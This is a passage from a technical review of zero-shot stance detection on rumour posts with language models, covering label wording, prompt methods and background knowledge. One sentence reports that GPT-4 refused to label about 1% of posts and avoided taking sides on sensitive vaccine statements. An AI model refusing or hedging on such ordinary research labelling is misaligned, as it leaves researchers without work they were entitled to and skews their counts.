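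Compound statements cause a different problem. The claim about hospital patients had two parts: that 70% were fully vaccinated, and that this proved the vaccine didn't work. Someone could accept the figure but reject the conclusion, perhaps because most of the population had been vaccinated. Strictly, a post refutes the statement if it rejects either part, and supports it only if it accepts both. But many readers will see a post that repeats the figure without comment as support, and a prompt with three labels has no way to show that the post addresses only half of the statement.

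Other statements change their meaning over time. Nobody can judge the claim "Photo of Dutch protests is current", from Vykopal and colleagues' dataset, without knowing which photo and which date it refers to. Hou and colleagues' statement that the Queen had tested positive for the coronavirus was false when it circulated in 2020, but she did test positive in February 2022. A post from that month reporting her illness would match the old rumour almost word for word while describing a different event. During breaking news this can happen within hours. If the statement is "Two people have died in the flood", a later post saying "Five dead now" could be correcting it or updating it.

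### How to phrase a statement

A team can avoid many of these problems before it labels anything. The details in the third rewritten statement are invented.

| Draft | Problem | Rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccines and Bluetooth | This is a topic, so nobody can agree or disagree with it. | Vaccinated people emit Bluetooth signals. |
| Most hospital patients are vaccinated, which proves the vaccine doesn't work. | It makes two assertions. | Most hospital patients are vaccinated. / The vaccine doesn't work. |
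| Photo of Dutch protests is current. | It doesn't identify the photo or the date. | The photo of burning hay bales shows the Dutch protests of July 2022. |
| The vaccine doesn't prevent infection. | It contains a negation. | The vaccine prevents infection. (Swap *supports* and *refutes* afterwards.) |

The last change, rewording a negated statement as a positive one, is the least important. The evidence that negation causes errors comes mainly from Flan-T5, and the positive version can sound unlike anything people post. Splitting a compound statement is better justified, because one label can't record two different answers, however good the model is.

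The first rewritten statement, "Vaccinated people emit Bluetooth signals", is still ambiguous because it could mean all vaccinated people, most of them or just some. A post that says "My uncle does but my aunt doesn't" supports the "some" reading but contradicts the "all" reading. The team could write "some vaccinated people" or explain in the prompt which reading it wants.

Whoever writes the reference statement also has to decide how specific to make it. The posts about the nurse, the retirement home and the spike proteins would support "Covid vaccines are harmful", so the number of supporting posts would be a poor measure of support for any one rumour. If the statement is very detailed, posts that spread a variant of it are classified as *neither*, as 175 were in Jiang and colleagues' dataset. Judging each post against both a broad and a narrow version would separate these variants from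 posts that are off the subject, but would require twice as many judgements.

To check whether its model judges the statement itself, the team can run a sample of posts a second time with the statement negated. *Supports* and *refutes* should swap, and *neither* should stay the same. At the VAST price, a second run of 1,000 posts through GPT-5.6 costs about $1.30 and needs no human labels. A post that gets *supports* both times has at least one wrong label. But a model can pass this check and still be wrong. If it takes the joke about the vaccinated father literally, it will probably do so in both runs, and the check will miss the error because the two wrong labels are consistent with each other.

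## How much the choice of label words changes the answer

Small models often classify a post differently when "support" is replaced with "agree" in the list of options, even though the question stays the same. Li, Zhao and Scarton (2024) measured this effect in *Label Set Optimization via Activation Distribution Kurtosis for Zero-Shot Classification* by changing only the label words in the prompt.

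Researchers tested label words on nine English stance datasets, using three main models, Flan-T5-xl (3 billion parameters), Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 (8 billion each). For each dataset, they tried between 31 and 248 sets of single-word labels, taken from existing datasets, a dictionary of synonyms and suggestions by Claude. The best set scored more than 0.1 higher than the worst for every model on every dataset.

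Five of the datasets, including RumourEval, have full statements as targets. Snopes pairs news texts with fact-checked claims, Emergent pairs headlines with rumours, and Perspectrum and IBM pair arguments with debate claims. The table shows the worst and best scores on the validation data, with the score for the dataset's own label words in brackets. Scores are weighted F2 for RumourEval and macro-F1 for the others.

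| Dataset | Flan-T5-xl | Llama 3 | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snopes | 0.58–0.81 (0.75) | 0.54–0.77 (0.66) | 0.44–0.75 (0.66) |
| Emergent | 0.49–0.74 (0.65) | 0.39–0.74 (0.47) | 0.17–0.66 (0.49) |
| Perspectrum | 0.84–0.94 (0.94) | 0.74–0.87 (0.80) | 0.38–0.91 (0.81) |
| IBM claims | 0.81–0.96 (0.94) | 0.59–0.83 (0.68) | 0.30–0.90 (0.76) |
| RumourEval | 0.28–0.76 (0.38) | 0.29–0.66 (0.52) | 0.32–0.58 (0.48) |

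On RumourEval, Flan-T5-xl scored 0.38 with the dataset's own labels (*support*, *deny*, *query* and *comment*) and 0.76 with *confirm*, *reject*, *question* and *neutral*. Testing only the dataset's labels would have made the model seem bad at the task.

The gap between the best and worst scores exaggerates the effect of an ordinary choice of label words, because the gap widens as more sets are tried, and RumourEval had 248. The standard deviation across sets was only 0.03 to 0.11, depending on the model and dataset. The very low scores come from sets that made a model give nearly everything the same label. For example, with *pro*, *con* and *neutral*, Llama 3 chose *con* far too often on Emergent.

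### Order, longer labels and definitions

Changing the order of the options usually mattered less than changing the words. On average, reordering changed Flan-T5-xl's scores by 0.01 to 0.04 and Llama 3's by 0.03 to 0.08. Llama 3.1's scores changed by 0.13 on Snopes and 0.16 on Emergent, which is hard to reconcile with Li and colleagues' description of the influence of order as limited. Reordering a good set of words never raised scores by as much as 0.1 and could lower them by more than 0.2, while some poor sets improved substantially.

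Longer labels, such as "agree with the claim" instead of "agree", mostly changed scores by less than 0.06. Some changes were larger. Lengthening the labels in one good set lowered Llama 3's score on RumourEval by more than 0.2, while lengthening those in one poor set raised Llama 3.1's score on the IBM claims by 0.2.

A definition of each label ought to make the choice of word matter less, since the model no longer has to guess what the word means. Li and colleagues tested this on the worst sets for two datasets:

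| Dataset and model | Worst label words | Without definitions | With definitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snopes, Llama 3 | supportive, opposed | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| Snopes, Flan-T5-xl | for, against | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| Emergent, Llama 3 | pro, con, neutral | 0.39 | 0.56 |
| Emergent, Flan-T5-xl | support, deny, neutral | 0.49 | 0.38 |

Definitions helped in three cases out of four, but none of the four reached the score of the best words without definitions.

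### Why synonyms behave differently

The choice of label words changes the answer partly because each word has its own prior probability, so a common word has an advantage whatever the post says. This may be why Flan-T5-xl answered *support* for almost every SemEval tweet when the options were *support*, *deny* and *neither*.

The label words also differ in meaning. Someone who writes "I knew it, the jab gives you Bluetooth" supports the rumour but doesn't confirm it, since confirming suggests independent knowledge. *Refute* can suggest evidence where *deny* doesn't. *Endorse* suggests approval, which fits badly with "Two people have died in the flood". *Pro* and *con* make little sense as stances on a statement about Bluetooth signals.

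However, the label word that scores best isn't always the one that describes the class most accurately. *Confirm* is narrower than the *support* class in RumourEval, yet it was in Flan-T5-xl's best-scoring set of label words. Perhaps its narrowness offset the model's tendency to answer *support* too often, but the experiment can't separate the two effects.

### Choosing words from neuron activations

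Li and colleagues looked for a way to find good label words without labelled posts. Activity in the model's last layer predicted, to some extent, which words would do well. Good label words tended to go with fewer neurons whose activation was far from the rest. The prompt's perplexity, a measure of how improbable its text is under the model, didn't predict which words would do well.

Kurtosis measures how much such outliers dominate. If *a* is the activation of a neuron and *μ* is the average over all the neurons, then:

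kurtosis = mean of (*a* − *μ*)⁴ / (mean of (*a* − *μ*)²)²

If five of ten neurons have an activation of 1 and the other five have −1, the mean is 0, both averages in the kurtosis formula are 1, and the kurtosis is 1. If nine neurons have an activation of 0 and one has 10, the mean is 1 and the kurtosis is 657/9² ≈ 8.1. The single outlier accounts for nearly all of the 657 because the formula raises each difference from the mean to the fourth power.

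The selection method, LOADS, has five steps:

1. Write candidate sets of label words, with the classes in the same order in each.
2. Insert each set into the prompt and run the model on about 100 unlabelled posts.
3. For each post, record the neuron activations in the feed-forward part of the last layer when the model produces the first token of its answer.
4. Calculate the kurtosis of those activations and average it over the posts.
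5. Use the set with the lowest average.

The method requires no training and only one forward pass for each post and set of label words, so testing 62 candidate sets on 100 posts takes 6,200 passes. The table compares the dataset's own label words with the selected ones on the test data.

| Model | Snopes | Emergent | IBM claims | RumourEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (8B) | 0.44 → 0.55 | 0.34 → 0.59 | 0.55 → 0.77 | 0.35 → 0.41 |
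| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.44 → 0.62 | 0.43 → 0.64 | 0.68 → 0.89 | 0.35 → 0.36 |
| Gemma 2 (9B) | 0.65 → 0.62 | 0.57 → 0.60 | 0.87 → 0.92 | 0.48 → 0.49 |
| Flan-T5-xl (3B) | 0.73 → 0.69 | 0.56 → 0.58 | 0.90 → 0.94 | 0.38 → 0.48 |
| Flan-T5-xxl (13B) | 0.78 → 0.69 | 0.56 → 0.59 | 0.96 → 0.96 | 0.20 → 0.39 |

The two Llama models gained a lot of accuracy, except on RumourEval, where the changes were small. The other three models mostly gained a little, but all three lost accuracy on Snopes. The method is unreliable because kurtosis and accuracy are only moderately correlated. For Llama 3, the correlation ranged from −0.17 to −0.58 across the nine datasets. Nobody has explained why the two are correlated.

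The selected words depended more on the model than on the dataset. For Llama 3, they were *endorse* and *deny* on every stance dataset, so a team that uses one model could probably keep the same words for each new rumour. But Li and colleagues made sure that their 100 posts included every class, which requires some knowledge of the labels. A random sample of posts about a new rumour might contain no refutations.

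### Correcting for a word's prior probability

Another approach keeps the words and adjusts their probabilities. Liusie, Manakul and Gales (2023), in *Mitigating Word Bias in Zero-shot Prompt-based Classifiers*, multiply each label's probability by a weight and then choose the label with the highest result. They set the weights in two ways without using labelled texts:

- *Empty input.* This is the correction that Aiyappa and colleagues used, dividing by the word's probability when the prompt contains no text to classify.
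- *Prior matching.* A program adjusts the weights until the average probability of each label over the whole collection matches an assumed share, normally the same for every label.

On SNLI, a standard entailment test, Flan-T5-large averaged 45.2% accuracy over six prompts and 64 sets of label words. The empty-input correction raised this to 75.2% and prior matching to 78.5%. Weights chosen using the correct answers reached 79.4%, so prior matching removed nearly all the bias that reweighting could remove. The uncorrected model predicted *neutral* too rarely because the words for the other two labels started with higher probabilities.

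Equal shares are a bad assumption for most rumours. Suppose an unbiased model's average probabilities are 5% for *supports*, 5% for *refutes* and 90% for *neither*, matching the true shares. Dividing each post's probabilities by these averages approximates prior matching with equal shares. A post with probabilities of 10% for *supports* and 90% for *neither* would then score 0.10/0.05 = 2 for *supports* and 0.90/0.90 = 1 for *neither*, so the correction would turn a right answer into a wrong one. A team could enter the true shares instead, but those are often what it wants to find out.

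The empty-input version has a different flaw, because *neither* is the right label for an empty post. A good model should give *neither* a high probability there, and dividing by that probability then lowers its score for *neither* on real posts.

Neither study compares kurtosis with these corrections, but the methods address different problems. Reweighting can offset a model's tendency to favor a word regardless of the input, but it can't change what the word means. Even with the best weights, accuracy on SNLI had a standard deviation of about eight points across combinations of prompt and label words. Many hosted models also don't provide the neuron activations needed for kurtosis or the token probabilities needed for reweighting.

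### Whether larger and newer models still depend on the wording

Better prompts remove some of the sensitivity to wording. Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification*, argue that many earlier tests used prompts that barely described the task. On multiple-choice questions, accuracy varied by 20 to 30 points across minimal prompts but only two or three across prompts with clear instructions. On some text classification tasks, though, clear instructions made results worse or less stable, mainly in models without instruction tuning. All the models had 3 to 13 billion parameters, and none of the tasks was stance classification.

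The best evidence on newer models comes from *Measuring Definition Sensitivity in LLM Annotation of Social Science Concepts* (Mamaev, Vergani and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.6 27B and Claude Sonnet 5 definitions of six concepts, such as protest and hate speech. The models labelled each text *include*, *exclude* or *indeterminate*. Paraphrasing a definition without altering its rules changed between 1.4% and 22.2% of the labels. Replacing it with another researcher's competing definition changed between 2.9% and 61.0%, and always more than a paraphrase did.

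On climate contrarianism, the concept closest to a stance, the figures were 8% to 12% for a paraphrase and 20% to 30% for a competing definition. Newer models are therefore still sensitive to wording, but they respond more to a change in the definition, as they should.

Some of the paraphrase effect in Sonnet 5 is probably random variation. When Mamaev and colleagues reran a small sample of texts about assassinations with an identical prompt, 12.2% of Sonnet's labels changed, about the same share as with a paraphrase (12.1%). For texts about protests, 5.0% changed on a rerun and 12.0% with a paraphrase.

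Label names can override the definitions given in a prompt. In *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026) reassigned the definitions in three sets of political labels to the wrong names, as if a prompt defined *march* as a rally. A model that followed the prompt would answer with the name now attached to the matching definition. Llama-3.3-70B did so for 24.5% of the texts about protests and used the names' original meanings for 57.0%. With 49 policy labels, it never followed the reassigned definitions.

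*Do LLMs Adhere to Label Definitions?* (2025) reached a more favourable conclusion, that models generally give an explicit definition more weight than their existing associations with a label. But while correct definitions improved the small model Phi-3's performance by nearly a third, slightly incorrect ones still improved it by about a fifth, which is hard to explain if the model reads definitions closely.

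Mishra and colleagues' test is deliberately extreme, since no researcher would define *supports* as disagreement. But it suggests that a definition works best when it refines the ordinary meaning of its label. If *supports* has to include people who share a headline without comment, a label such as *supports or repeats* may be safer than relying on the definition alone.

None of these studies tests synonyms for the stance labels on a large model from 2026. The closest result is from Lee and colleagues, where topic-specific labels improved Claude Sonnet 4.6's performance, but those labels also identified what the dispute was about. Ranges as wide as Flan-T5-xl's on RumourEval seem unlikely in a model that follows instructions well. Smaller effects are likely, and a different label on 5% of posts could still distort the count of a rare class.

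### What to do with posts that take no side

Some prompts have no label for a post that takes no side. The prompt in *Are Stereotypes Leading LLMs' Zero-Shot Stance Detection?* (2025) requires a one-word answer, either FAVOR or AGAINST. This suits a dataset in which every text takes a side, but few searches return only such texts.

In *The Infrastructure Divide*, the model labelled 246 of 798 Reddit posts as against data centres, 96 as in favour and 456 as neither. Among the posts with a stance, 28% were in favour. If a two-option prompt had split the 456 "neither" posts evenly, the share in favour would have been (96 + 228)/798 = 41%. If the model had tended to label those posts *against*, the share could have been as low as 96/798 = 12%.

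Splitting *neither* into several labels preserves more information. *Zero-shot Tweet-Level Stance Detection Enhanced by External Knowledge* (2026) separates *neutral* from *irrelevant*. For rumours, it might be useful to split it into *unrelated*, *no position* and *unclear*. If many posts are labelled *unrelated*, the search may have been too broad. The model may need to see the thread around each post if many are labelled *unclear*.

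But splitting *neither* into three options can also change the totals. If the model gives *supports* a probability of 0.40 and each of the three no-side options 0.20, *supports* wins even though those three add up to 0.60. If token probabilities are available, the team can avoid this by adding the three together before choosing a label. Otherwise, it should run a sample with a single *neither* option and compare the totals.

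The definitions of the labels matter most at the boundary between *neutral* and the other labels. In *Can Decision Models Understand Stance?*, 609 of Claude Sonnet 5's 710 errors on the Chinese conversations involved *neutral*, and GPT-5.6's errors were similar. *How Different, or Different How?* (2026) compared two labellings of people's views on aspects of hunting. The two labellings differed on 62% of the views labelled neutral in the first, and on 12% of the others.

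Three kinds of post show how a definition moves cases from one class to another:

- **A headline shared without comment**, such as "Doctor says vaccinated people emit Bluetooth signals", is *neutral* under the prompt in *Can Decision Models Understand Stance?* but *supports* under the template shown earlier.
- **A sceptical question**, such as "Has anyone actually checked this Bluetooth story?" *MoPrO-SD* (2026), a method for improving stance prompts automatically, starts from a definition that makes simply asking a question *neutral*. Lee and colleagues' annotation guide treats scepticism about a claim as a sign of *fact-check*.
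- **A post with too little information.** Mamaev and colleagues' fake-news definitions asked for facts that single-sentence claims didn't contain. With one definition, Sonnet 5 labelled four whole batches *indeterminate* and the other eight *exclude*. When they reran one of the four, all 50 labels changed to *exclude*.

Most people would easily understand the first two posts. They would disagree about the label only because nobody had told them which rule to use.

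### A procedure without labelled posts

A team with no labelled posts can't measure accuracy, but it can find out how much its results depend on the wording.

1. Choose words that fit a statement, such as *agrees* and *disagrees*, not words for a policy, such as *pro* and *con*. Define each one, and include explicit rules for uncommented headlines, questions, unrelated posts and unclear ones.
2. Write two more versions with different words but identical rules, and put the options in two orders for each. Run all six on 300 randomly chosen posts. At the VAST price, this costs about $2.30 with GPT-5.6.
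3. Rerun one version unchanged, to see how many labels change by chance.
4. Drop any version that gives almost every post the same label while the others don't.
5. Read the posts on which the remaining versions disagree. If they have something in common, such as sarcasm or a missing rule, revise the definitions and repeat.
6. Fix one version before labelling the full collection, and report how far the count of each label varied between versions.

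As with the negation check, agreement between versions doesn't show that they are right. With a downloadable model, the team could also use kurtosis to choose between the versions, but the losses on Snopes are a reason not to rely on it alone.

### A procedure with 100 labelled posts

Testing fifty sets of label words on 100 labelled posts and keeping the best can overestimate that set's accuracy. Suppose all fifty have a true accuracy of 80%. Each score would have a standard error of four percentage points, so if the errors were independent, the best of the fifty would score about 89% despite being no better than the others.

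It is safer to compare two or three versions on half of the posts and use the other half only once, to check the final choice. Even with only two versions, a small difference may be due to chance. If they disagree on ten posts and exactly one of them is right each time, the better version has to be right on at least nine of the ten for chance to be an unlikely explanation.

The first half is more useful for improving the definitions. The team can read every error and decide whether the model broke a rule or no rule covered the case. *MoPrO-SD* automates some of this by having a language model rewrite one part of the prompt at a time, such as the definition of *neutral*, after reading earlier versions and their macro-F1 scores. With only 50 posts, those scores would be so noisy that the rewriting could easily fit the prompt to quirks of the sample.

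The team could also put some of the labelled posts into the prompt, though the method would no longer be zero-shot. Pecher and colleagues found that two examples per class reduced sensitivity to wording more consistently than any other remedy they tested. But in Mishra and colleagues' tests, examples similar to the text usually helped, while random ones made the results worse every time.

Examples also have to match the current label definitions. When Mishra and colleagues swapped the definitions of two labels but left the old labels on the examples, Llama-3.3-70B scored 0.39 on reports of political violence, measured against the new definitions. Relabelling the examples to match raised the score to 0.79. If a team decides halfway through a project to count sceptical questions as refutations, it has to relabel its examples as well as edit the definition.

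The final check on the other 50 posts only roughly estimates the model's accuracy. If the model labels 40 of them correctly, its true accuracy could plausibly be between 67% and 89%.

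## Whether reasoning steps and background knowledge help

A model may misread a post even when the prompt defines the labels clearly. Researchers have tried to prevent this by having the model write out its reasoning before choosing a label and by adding facts about the target to the prompt.

An early comparison by Cruickshank and Ng (2023), in *Prompting and Fine-Tuning Open-Sourced Large Language Models for Stance Classification*, covered ten open models, six Twitter datasets and seven prompts:

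1. *Task only* asks for the post's stance without naming a target.
2. *Definition* adds a definition of stance.
3. *Target, instruction* adds the target and tells the model to analyse the post's stance towards it.
4. *Target, question* puts the same request as a question.
5. *Examples* adds labelled posts, so it is not zero-shot.
6. *Chain-of-thought* asks the model to explain the stance step by step, then asks for the label.
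7. *COLA* has the model analyse the post in several roles and argue opposing views before it decides.

The table gives the average macro-F1 of the eight models tested with all seven prompts. The targets in the first two datasets are full statements.

| Prompt | Covid-19 misconceptions | Breaking-news rumours | SemEval-2016 | 2016 US election |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.38 | 0.35 |
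| Definition | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| Target, instruction | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.46 | 0.39 |
| Target, question | 0.29 | 0.20 | 0.46 | 0.38 |
| Examples | 0.39 | 0.22 | 0.48 | 0.45 |
| Chain-of-thought | 0.32 | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| COLA | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.36 |

Cruickshank and Ng recommend either examples or chain-of-thought. The averages support examples, but the case for chain-of-thought is weak. It beat the bare task prompt, but so did simply naming the target. Compared with naming the target, chain-of-thought gained almost nothing on the misconceptions and lost four points on SemEval.

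No prompt was best for every model. On the Covid-19 misconceptions, switching from the target instruction to chain-of-thought raised Falcon 7B's score from 0.14 to 0.23 but lowered Llama-2 7B Chat's from 0.19 to 0.12. COLA did poorly on average but produced the best single SemEval score, 0.69 with the model UL2.

Some of these differences come from formatting. Cruickshank and Ng counted an answer as neutral unless it contained exactly one recognisable stance. UL2 nearly always gave a usable answer, but the small model Phi-2 did so for 74% of posts with the bare prompt, 67% with chain-of-thought and only 37% with COLA. Cruickshank and Ng label these figures as accuracy in their table, but the figures make sense only as shares of usable answers, since only 50.8% of usable answers were correct according to the text.

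### Reasoning before the label

Chain-of-thought can change the label because a model calculates each token from all the text before it, including its own reasoning. Take the post "omg my dad got vaccinated yesterday and I just connected him to bluetooth" and the statement "Vaccinated people emit Bluetooth signals". In one invented answer, the model writes, "Nobody can pair a phone with a person. The author is making fun of the rumour, so the post refutes it." In another, it starts with "The author reports a Bluetooth connection to a vaccinated man" and would then most likely choose *supports*. Chain-of-thought takes one call to the model, or two if the label is requested in a separate prompt.

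Results for chain-of-thought prompting vary widely. *MSME* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that it beat a plain prompt by about three points on each of three datasets. Beck and colleagues tested four open models, and all four scored lower with chain-of-thought on three of the four datasets. On SemEval tweets, GPT-OSS-20B fell from 62.5 to 53.5.

The setup may explain those losses. Beck and colleagues added "let's think step by step" to the prompt but restricted the output to the label options, which may have kept some models from writing out their reasoning. Qwen2.5-32B's macro-F1 on Covid-19 tweets fell from 61.9 to 13.4, whereas always answering *favour* would have scored about 20. A drop that large looks more like a problem with the output format than with the reasoning.

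### Premises, debates and rival explanations

Later methods give the reasoning more structure. **Stance Reasoner**, by Taranukhin, Shwartz and Milios (2024), has the model generate background premises and draw a conclusion from them. For the Bluetooth post, the premises might be that a Bluetooth connection needs a transmitter, that a vaccine doesn't contain one and that many people joked about the rumour, and the conclusion that the post's author is joking too. As Beck and colleagues describe it, the prompt includes hand-written reasoning examples, so the method is not strictly zero-shot. It also samples several answers and takes the majority label, so the number of calls depends on the number of samples.

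**COLA** calls the model six times for each post. In the first three calls, the model analyses the post as a linguist, a subject expert and a heavy social media user. The linguist might comment on the mock surprise of "omg", the expert might explain the rumour, and the social media user might recognise a popular joke. In the next two calls, the model argues that the post supports the statement and that the post opposes it. In the last call, it weighs the arguments and chooses a label.

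*Tree-of-Counterfactual Prompting for Zero-Shot Stance Detection* (Weinzierl and Harabagiu, 2024) uses four calls to the model. In the first three, the model explains why the post might have each label, one label per call. For *supports*, it might say that the author reports a real connection; for *refutes*, that the claim is too absurd to be sincere; and for *neither*, that a joke needn't express a position. In the fourth call, the model compares the strengths and weaknesses of the explanations and picks a label. Weinzierl and Harabagiu argue that ordinary chain-of-thought commits the model to one explanation too early.

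Zhang and colleagues compared these methods with their own system, MSME, described in a later subsection. The scores are the average F1 for *favour* and *against* on the first two datasets, and macro-F1 on Weibo, a Chinese platform. All the models appear to be versions of GPT-3.5.

| Method | Calls per post | SemEval-2016 | P-Stance | Weibo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 1 | 59.5 | 72.4 | 48.3 |
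| Chain-of-thought | 1 or 2 | 63.0 | 75.3 | 51.4 |
| Stance Reasoner | 1 per sample | 66.8 | 80.0 | 50.8 |
| COLA | 6 | 70.5 | 83.4 | 54.3 |
| Tree-of-Counterfactual | 4 | 69.4 | 79.7 | 55.7 |
| MSME | at least 4 | 74.7 | 85.1 | 68.5 |

Every method beat the plain prompt on every dataset. But Zhang and colleagues took COLA's first two scores and Tree-of-Counterfactual's SemEval score from the original papers, so those gains may partly reflect differences in prompts or model versions. COLA's 11-point gain on SemEval contrasts with Cruickshank and Ng's results, in which COLA did slightly worse on average than a prompt that only named the target.

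The Weibo targets are worded like full statements, but the *favour* label records approval of an event. For example, one target is that a violent man's wife and daughter "faced cyberbullying", and a comment counts as *favour* if it says they deserved it. This differs from supporting a rumour, which a post does by presenting the rumour as true.

### Rival explanations on full statements

Weinzierl and Harabagiu's tests are more relevant to rumours. One of their datasets, CoVaxFrames, pairs tweets with 113 full statements about Covid-19 vaccines, such as a claim that the vaccine is unsafe for unborn babies. The table shows GPT-4's average F1 for *supports* and *refutes*. It also shows how many of the posts that take a side GPT-4 labelled correctly, calculated from the published recall.

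| Prompt | SemEval-2016, F1 | Correct, of 1,019 | CoVaxFrames, F1 | Correct, of 1,909 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 67.9 | 663 | 62.5 | 885 |
| Chain-of-thought | 70.5 | 550 | 71.3 | 1,148 |
| Tree-of-Counterfactual | 77.1 | 623 | 79.1 | 1,305 |

On SemEval, the method raised F1 by nine points, although it labelled 40 fewer supporting and opposing tweets correctly. It found 223 of the 304 supporting tweets, up from 109, but 400 of the 715 opposing ones, down from 554. F1 rose because it weights both labels equally and because the model gave fewer wrong *supports* and *refutes* labels.

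The improvement is much clearer on the full statements, where GPT-4 correctly labelled 420 more of the posts that take a side than it did with the plain prompt. Ordinary chain-of-thought accounted for 263 of those. However, the plain prompt was a weak baseline, since it found only 32% of the supporting posts.

Even the best method mislabelled 723 of the 2,285 CoVaxFrames posts. Weinzierl and Harabagiu report that GPT-4 tended not to choose a side on sensitive statements, including one that called the vaccine "a satanic plan to microchip people". It also refused to process about 1% of the posts, which counted as *neither*.

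The three explanations may be less independent than they appear. One SemEval tweet says it is ironic that "the alarmists are the actual 'deniers'". When told to explain why this tweet accepted climate change as a concern, GPT-4 concluded that its author was probably dismissive. When told to explain why it took no stance, GPT-4 replied that it did take one. The final call therefore compared three texts that all leaned towards *refutes*, which was the gold label. But if the model misreads a joke, all three explanations could repeat the mistake.

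### Adding an encyclopedia article

Some posts are hard to understand without background facts. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a tweet complaining that "someone who has 3 homes" and a lucrative book deal is "ranting about the rich". A reader who knows this is a common complaint about Bernie Sanders can see that the tweet opposes him. An obvious way to supply such facts is to put an article about the target in the prompt.

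In *Is External Information Useful for Stance Detection with LLMs?*, Nguyen and Kim (2025) tested whether background information helps eight models from 2024 classify stance in tweets about 12 people and topics. Adding Wikipedia text lowered accuracy in all 24 combinations of model and dataset, and adding web search results lowered it in 22. Larger models generally lost less accuracy. Wikipedia text lowered Qwen2.5-32B's accuracy by 0.8 to 3.2 points, compared with 2.4 to 12.6 for Llama-3.2-3B.

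The macro-F1 results look more mixed, because adding Wikipedia text raised macro-F1 in four of the eight P-Stance tests. But the macro-F1 scores on P-Stance are oddly low compared with accuracy. Without the article, Qwen2.5-14B had 81.7% accuracy and a macro-F1 of 54.2, about two thirds as high. That would happen if the average included a third label, which no P-Stance tweet has, so accuracy is probably the better guide on that dataset.

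The paper's headline figure, a macro-F1 drop of up to 27.9 points, is for Wikipedia text that Nguyen and Kim deliberately slanted against the target. With unslanted text, the largest drops were 15.7 points for Wikipedia and 18.3 for web search.

To find out why the added text did harm, Nguyen and Kim had each model label the stance of the article itself. They then measured:

net adoption = share of tweets given the article's stance when the prompt includes the article − share given that stance when it doesn't

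Net adoption measures how far a model's labels shift towards an article's stance, as classified by the model, when it is given the article. For example, if a model classifies an article as opposing its target and labels 30% of tweets *against* without the article and 38% with it, net adoption is 8 percentage points. Average net adoption was positive in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset analysed. Among labels that moved towards the article's stance, more became wrong than became right. Chain-of-thought prompts with an instruction not to adopt the article's stance didn't solve the problem.

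A team tracking the Bluetooth rumour would have an obvious article to add, a fact-check. These results suggest that it could push labels towards *refutes* because it refutes the rumour itself, although Nguyen and Kim didn't test rumours.

### Explaining the target or explaining the post

Short descriptions of the target have worked better. Beck and colleagues had GPT-4o mini write one for each target and added it to the prompts of four other models. On average, the descriptions raised zero-shot macro-F1 by 5.1 points on SemEval tweets and 3.5 on the tweets about company mergers, but made almost no difference on German tweets about Covid-19 measures.

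Adding an explanation of each post lowered the average on all four datasets, by 1.0 to 4.1 points. GPT-4o mini was instructed to give context without interpreting the tweet, but on every dataset except the mergers, 40% to 49% of its explanations contained words that suggested a stance. In the zero-shot tests on those three datasets, explanations with such words generally did more harm than those without them. Like the Wikipedia articles, they may have supplied an opinion along with the facts.

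It is harder to explain why a short description helped when an encyclopedia article didn't. Nguyen and Kim found no correlation between an article's length and the change in performance, so length may not be the reason. The two studies also used different models, and neither tried both kinds of text.

For the Bluetooth rumour, the safest addition is probably a sentence or two that explain the reference without arguing for or against it, such as "In 2021, a rumour spread that vaccinated people appeared as Bluetooth devices. Some people repeated it seriously and others joked about it." This tells the model that some posts may be jokes, but not which ones.

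### Systems that combine knowledge and reasoning

MSME combines background text with several kinds of reasoning and doesn't train any part of the system. For each target, it first searches the web and keeps the three most relevant passages. A model also writes out what *favour* and *against* mean for that target, guided by four examples from other targets. Three further prompts then examine each post:

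- A "knowledge expert" selects the relevant facts, such as that a vaccine contains no transmitter.
- A "label expert" divides each label into more specific positions, such as "believes the rumour" and "repeats it as a warning", and chooses the best fit.
- A "pragmatic expert" looks for irony and other rhetoric, and should notice the joke about the father.

A final prompt combines their answers into a label. The method takes at least four model calls per post, plus the work done once per target.

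The background passages and explicit labels alone produced more than half of the total gain on SemEval, P-Stance and Weibo. With GPT-3.5, they raised the SemEval score from 59.5 to 68.0, and adding the experts raised it to 74.7. A single prompt combining the experts' tasks scored 71.8 on SemEval, so a team could get most of the benefit without the extra calls.

These results seem to contradict Nguyen and Kim's, but the simpler version of MSME added explicit labels along with the passages, and the labels may account for most of the effect. The knowledge expert also filters the search results. When Zhang and colleagues added irrelevant text to the Weibo background, the score fell by 4.4 points without this expert and by 1.6 with it.

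Reflective chain-of-thought extends the Tree-of-Counterfactual method. The version in *Zero-shot Tweet-Level Stance Detection Enhanced by External Knowledge* uses four labels, including *irrelevant*. For each label, the model explains why that label might fit the post, criticises the explanation and rewrites the post so that the label would fit. To make *supports* fit the Bluetooth post, it might write "This is not a joke: my phone really did find my dad." If every step is a separate call, this takes 12 calls per post.

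The full system, KIRP, then trains a smaller classifier on the resulting text, so it isn't strictly zero-shot. It scored 84.05 on SemEval. Tree-of-Counterfactual prompting with DeepSeek-V4, which involved no training, scored 83.91, and ordinary chain-of-thought with the same model scored 81.74. The paper doesn't report a score for DeepSeek-V4 with a plain prompt, so it can't show whether reasoning helped that model.

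### Why new methods do better in their inventors' tests

Weak baselines account for part of the reported gains. Zhang and colleagues' plain prompt scored 65.0 on tweets about Hillary Clinton. In the early ChatGPT study described above, a one-sentence prompt scored 78.0 on the same target with a version of GPT-3.5, higher than Zhang and colleagues' results for chain-of-thought (70.7) and Stance Reasoner (67.7). The model versions and test tweets may have differed, but the 13-point gap between the two plain prompts is larger than most of the gains reported for the new methods.

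The same method can get very different scores in different papers. GPT-3.5 with Tree-of-Counterfactual prompting scored 69.4 on SemEval in Weinzierl and Harabagiu's paper and 79.9 in the KIRP paper. The KIRP paper also included tweets about Trump, which may partly explain the difference. A new method that beats a score copied from an earlier paper may therefore have scored higher because it was tested differently, not because it is better.

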